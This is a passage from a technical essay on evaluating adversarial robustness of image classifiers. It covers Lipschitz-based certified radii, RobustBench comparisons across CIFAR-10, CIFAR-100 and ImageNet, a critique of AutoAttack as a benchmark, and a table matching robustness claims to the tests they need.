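Suppose the logits satisfy $\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$ for every change $\delta$. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance that the whole list of logits moves, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount is the most efficient way to change it. For every wrong class $k$,

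$$z_y(x+\delta)-z_k(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

which stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 2 and $L=3$, the certified ℓ2 radius is $2/(1.414\times3)\approx0.47$, just below the usual 0.5. No ℓ2 change up to that size can alter the predicted label. Dividing by $\sqrt{3072}$ gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of about 2.2/255, far below 8/255. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

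It is hard to find a valid $L$ that is also small. For a plain stack of layers, the product of the layers' largest stretch factors is valid, but ten layers that each stretch by up to 1.5 give $L\approx58$, which shrinks the certified radius for the same margin to 0.025. A low gradient or Jacobian penalty can't replace this bound, because $L$ has to hold everywhere around each test image.

TASER's theorems have a similar limit. They bound how far certain averages over the data can move when the distribution of inputs shifts by a limited amount, but an attacker needs only to change the labels predicted for individual inputs. Kozyra and Reinert say their results don't directly guarantee classification accuracy or adversarial robustness.

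The verified five-layer network on RobustBench has a proven lower bound of 32.24% on its robust accuracy and an upper bound of 32.64% from AutoAttack, so the certificate guarantees that no future attack can lower the measured figure by more than 0.4 points. Bounds this tight are rare, and Croce and colleagues note that they are especially rare for networks trained without regard to certification.

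Certificates can also bound a gain. Write $C$ for certified accuracy and $A$ for accuracy under attack, at the same norm and radius. Then

$$C_{\text{regularised}}-A_{\text{baseline}}\ \le\ \text{true gain}\ \le\ A_{\text{regularised}}-C_{\text{baseline}}.$$

If a new penalty produced a network with 35.0% certified accuracy and 36.0% accuracy under attack, its true gain over the verified network on these test images would be between 2.4 and 3.8 points, whatever attacks appear later. For two networks without certificates that score 52% and 50% under attack, the same formula gives a range from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 52.

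### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP scores 56.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.86% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, at the same radius.

Ten methods have an entry on both leaderboards with that architecture and without added images. Their rankings by best known robust accuracy are broadly similar on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.76. Large differences appear on both datasets, and the two methods ranked lowest on CIFAR-10 are also ranked lowest on CIFAR-100.

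Differences of about a point, the size that papers on regularisers usually report, are less dependable. The decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss leads AWP by 0.92 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.05 on CIFAR-100. The network from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* is 0.95 points ahead of the decoupled loss on CIFAR-10 and 1.56 points behind it on CIFAR-100. These aren't matched pairs, and tuning may explain part of the reversal, but choosing between the two from the CIFAR-10 results alone would have meant picking the wrong method for CIFAR-100.

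The threat model also changes on ImageNet. RobustBench halves the ℓ∞ radius from 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 4/255, but a 224 by 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. Changing every value by the full radius gives an ℓ2 change of about 6.1 on ImageNet, against 1.74 on CIFAR-10. There is no reason to expect a coefficient, certified radius or finite-difference step chosen on CIFAR-10 to suit ImageNet. Adversarial training on ImageNet also takes a lot of compute, which is why many regularisers, including TASER, have no results on the full dataset.

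### Is CIFAR-10 at 8/255 a poor proxy?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel et al., 2021) argues that the standard test is a poor indicator of practical robustness, partly because AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple program can detect them. The paper's detector is a random forest trained to separate attacked images from clean ones by their spatial frequencies. AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image, but the detector caught every attacked image. It missed 43% of the images from the Carlini-Wagner attack and 53% of those from DeepFool, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the network.

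Their second complaint is that results on tiny images don't carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the same type of detector missed 11% of the images AutoAttack produced, compared with about 4% at 64 by 64.

Robust accuracy depends on whether any harmful change exists within the radius, which these measurements do not test. A classifier with a detector in front of it is a new defence, and it needs to be tested with an attack designed to fool both parts. The AutoAttack images were not designed to evade the detector. The detector also flagged some clean images, and its published scores imply that about one alarm in fourteen was false.

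The choice of network also matters. Lorenz and colleagues used only networks without robust training, which a tiny change is usually enough to fool. AutoAttack's gradient attacks try to increase the loss and tend to use the whole radius anyway, so their perturbations are larger than those of attacks that stop as early as possible. On an adversarially trained network, the smallest change that causes an error is larger, so this difference might shrink. Their experiments don't show that a different benchmark would rank robust models, or regularisers, in a different order. The reversals between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are better evidence for their doubts about generalisation than the detection rates.

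*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, still cites this criticism as one reason for using a combination of the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead of AutoAttack. Its other reason is that AutoAttack pushes nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves nothing to compare. That is a problem for a survey of ordinary models, but running AutoAttack at a smaller radius would solve it without weakening the search. *Beyond Accuracy* also compares its own protocol with AutoAttack. In two experimental set-ups, robustness improved under its protocol but not under AutoAttack, though these differences were not statistically significant.

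Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient, a weaker claim than the benchmark's critics suggest they make. If they are right, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 works well as a filter before further tests.

### Tests to match the claim

A narrowly worded claim needs few extra tests. Each row of the table lists the tests that a wider claim needs in addition to a full AutoAttack and adaptive evaluation at ℓ∞ 8/255. Every test applies to both models in a matched pair.

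| Claim | Additional tests |
|---|---|
| More robust to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | None in other norms; a curve over radii from zero to beyond 8/255, to show where the gain starts and ends |
| More robust to small changes in general | AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5, an ℓ1 attack, and at least two attacks outside the ℓp norms that neither model met in training, with results for each attack and for the per-image worst case |
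| More robust to natural damage | CIFAR-10-C accuracy by corruption type, clean accuracy, the drop between them, and a trend from several unregularised models |
| Provably smoother | Certified accuracy at a stated norm and radius, next to accuracy under attack |
| Useful beyond CIFAR-10 | New matched pairs on CIFAR-100 and, if compute allows, on ImageNet at 4/255, with the coefficient tuned again on each |

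A paper that claims general robustness without qualification needs all but the fourth row, and it should keep the results separate.
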